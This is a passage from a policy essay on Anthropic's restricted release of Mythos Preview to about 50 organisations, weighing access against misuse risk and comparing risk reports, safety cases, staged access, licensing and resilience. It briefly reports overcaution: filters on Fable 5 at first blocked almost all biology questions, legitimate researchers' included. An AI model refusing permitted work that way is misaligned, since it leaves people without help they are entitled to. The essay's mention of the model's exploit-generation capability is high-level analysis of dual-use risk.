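A developer that withholds a dual-use model also keeps it from people who would use it well. The restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test of this so far. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

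In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Lie call Anthropic's decision to limit access responsible, but argue that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. The largest suppliers can repair browsers and operating systems first, while medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software must wait. Mythos Preview is probably weaker on the software that must wait, because its training data included less code of that kind. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could compensate for that weakness, while a defender with the same knowledge may have no access to the model.

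The first list of users also had surprising gaps. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that it did not include CISA, the US government's own cyber security agency, though Anthropic had briefed it beforehand. *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026) describes the resulting "asymmetry in access" from India's point of view and urges the country to update or replace its older systems.

Withholding a model would be especially hard to defend if attackers already had equally good tools. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. This is a serious objection, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. Mythos Preview also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. A public release would have given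 criminals and defenders that ability on the same day.

The selected defenders seem to have used their head start. *Mythos, Measured* (Mundakkal, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released 271 fixes from a single evaluation with Mythos Preview. The security vendor Panaseer reports more than 10,000 serious flaws across 50 partner organisations in about 30 days, or about seven a day for each partner. Both counts come from companies that sell related services. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, and Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, told GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, that most institutions have "nothing built to absorb this volume". If repairs are the bottleneck, giving the model to many more organisations would mostly lengthen their lists of unrepaired flaws.

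Safety may also explain only part of the restriction. In a discussion among company directors summarised by Tapestry Networks (2026), one director suggested that the restriction reflected a shortage of computing power as much as caution. If so, wider access might not have been possible in April anyway. A published threshold would have helped outsiders judge how much safety mattered, because they could have seen whether the model had crossed it.

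Overall, the evidence favours restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview for a period, but with a wider range of users. Schneier and Lie want Anthropic to give structured access to academics and to specialists in neglected kinds of software. One reader of their essay objected that professors would share the model with their students, and each new user does add to the risk of a leak. The same trade-off between access and risk exists in biology, where Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 at first blocked almost all questions, including legitimate researchers'.

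### Which alternatives still need a threshold?

Critics of thresholds have proposed several other ways to manage dangerous models, but most of these have a threshold somewhere inside them.

| Approach | What it does | Where a threshold remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports | The developer describes the risk of its models and why it went ahead | The point at which outsiders must review the report or someone must act |
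| Safety cases | The developer argues, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use | The meaning of "safe enough" |
| Staged access | Vetted users get the model first, then the public | The result that allows each wider release |
| Licensing | A regulator decides whether the developer may proceed | Which models need a licence, and what earns one |
| Resilience | Society improves its defences against misuse | None for the release itself |

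Anthropic chose to publish risk reports every three to six months. They also cover models that only its staff use, if those could pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, such as finding a way to attack its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. The company grades its progress in public but doesn't treat the goals as binding. Williams and Freund value the reports partly because no other leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But the February policy required outside review only when a model was "highly capable" and the company had removed significant parts of the report, and it didn't set a number for either of these thresholds.

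Williams and Freund would add commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals. They also suggest requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level. A threshold like this is much easier to honour than a promise to pause, because crossing it only changes who makes the decision.

Safety cases suit models whose dangers nobody can list in advance. The developer chooses its own protections and must convince a reviewer that they are enough. Karnofsky would favour regulation of this kind, modelled on US drug approval, if it had political support. But a skilled team can write a persuasive case for a model whose safety is doubtful. If the reviewer has no agreed level of acceptable risk, the outcome may depend on who argues better.

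Under staged access, a developer can learn from each group of users before it admits the next, and can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) would allow the developer to publish the weights at the end if it is confident that the model poses "minimal systemic risk". That condition is in effect a capability or risk threshold, applied at the one step the developer can't reverse. Without a written condition for each step, the developer can keep widening access until the model is public, only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

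A licence moves the final decision from the developer to the state, which answers the complaint that companies judge themselves. It could also solve the problem of unilateral pauses, at least within one country, because every competitor there would face the same rule. But the regulator would need a criterion for refusing a model, and the US government's interventions in 2026 showed how unpredictable such decisions can be without a published one.

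Resilience is the only approach that can work without a release threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences at the places where attacks happen, such as email scanners, because these work whichever model the attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Such defences would also help against open models. But hospitals, banks and governments bear most of the cost, rather than the companies that create the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no legal tool yet makes developers pay their share.

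Defenders also need to know what to prepare for and how soon, so Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing models for dangerous capabilities but use the results to warn everyone else early. A bank that learns in January that models can carry out an entire attack may need until June to replace its oldest systems. If the model goes on sale in February, the warning comes too late, and someone has to decide whether to delay the release.
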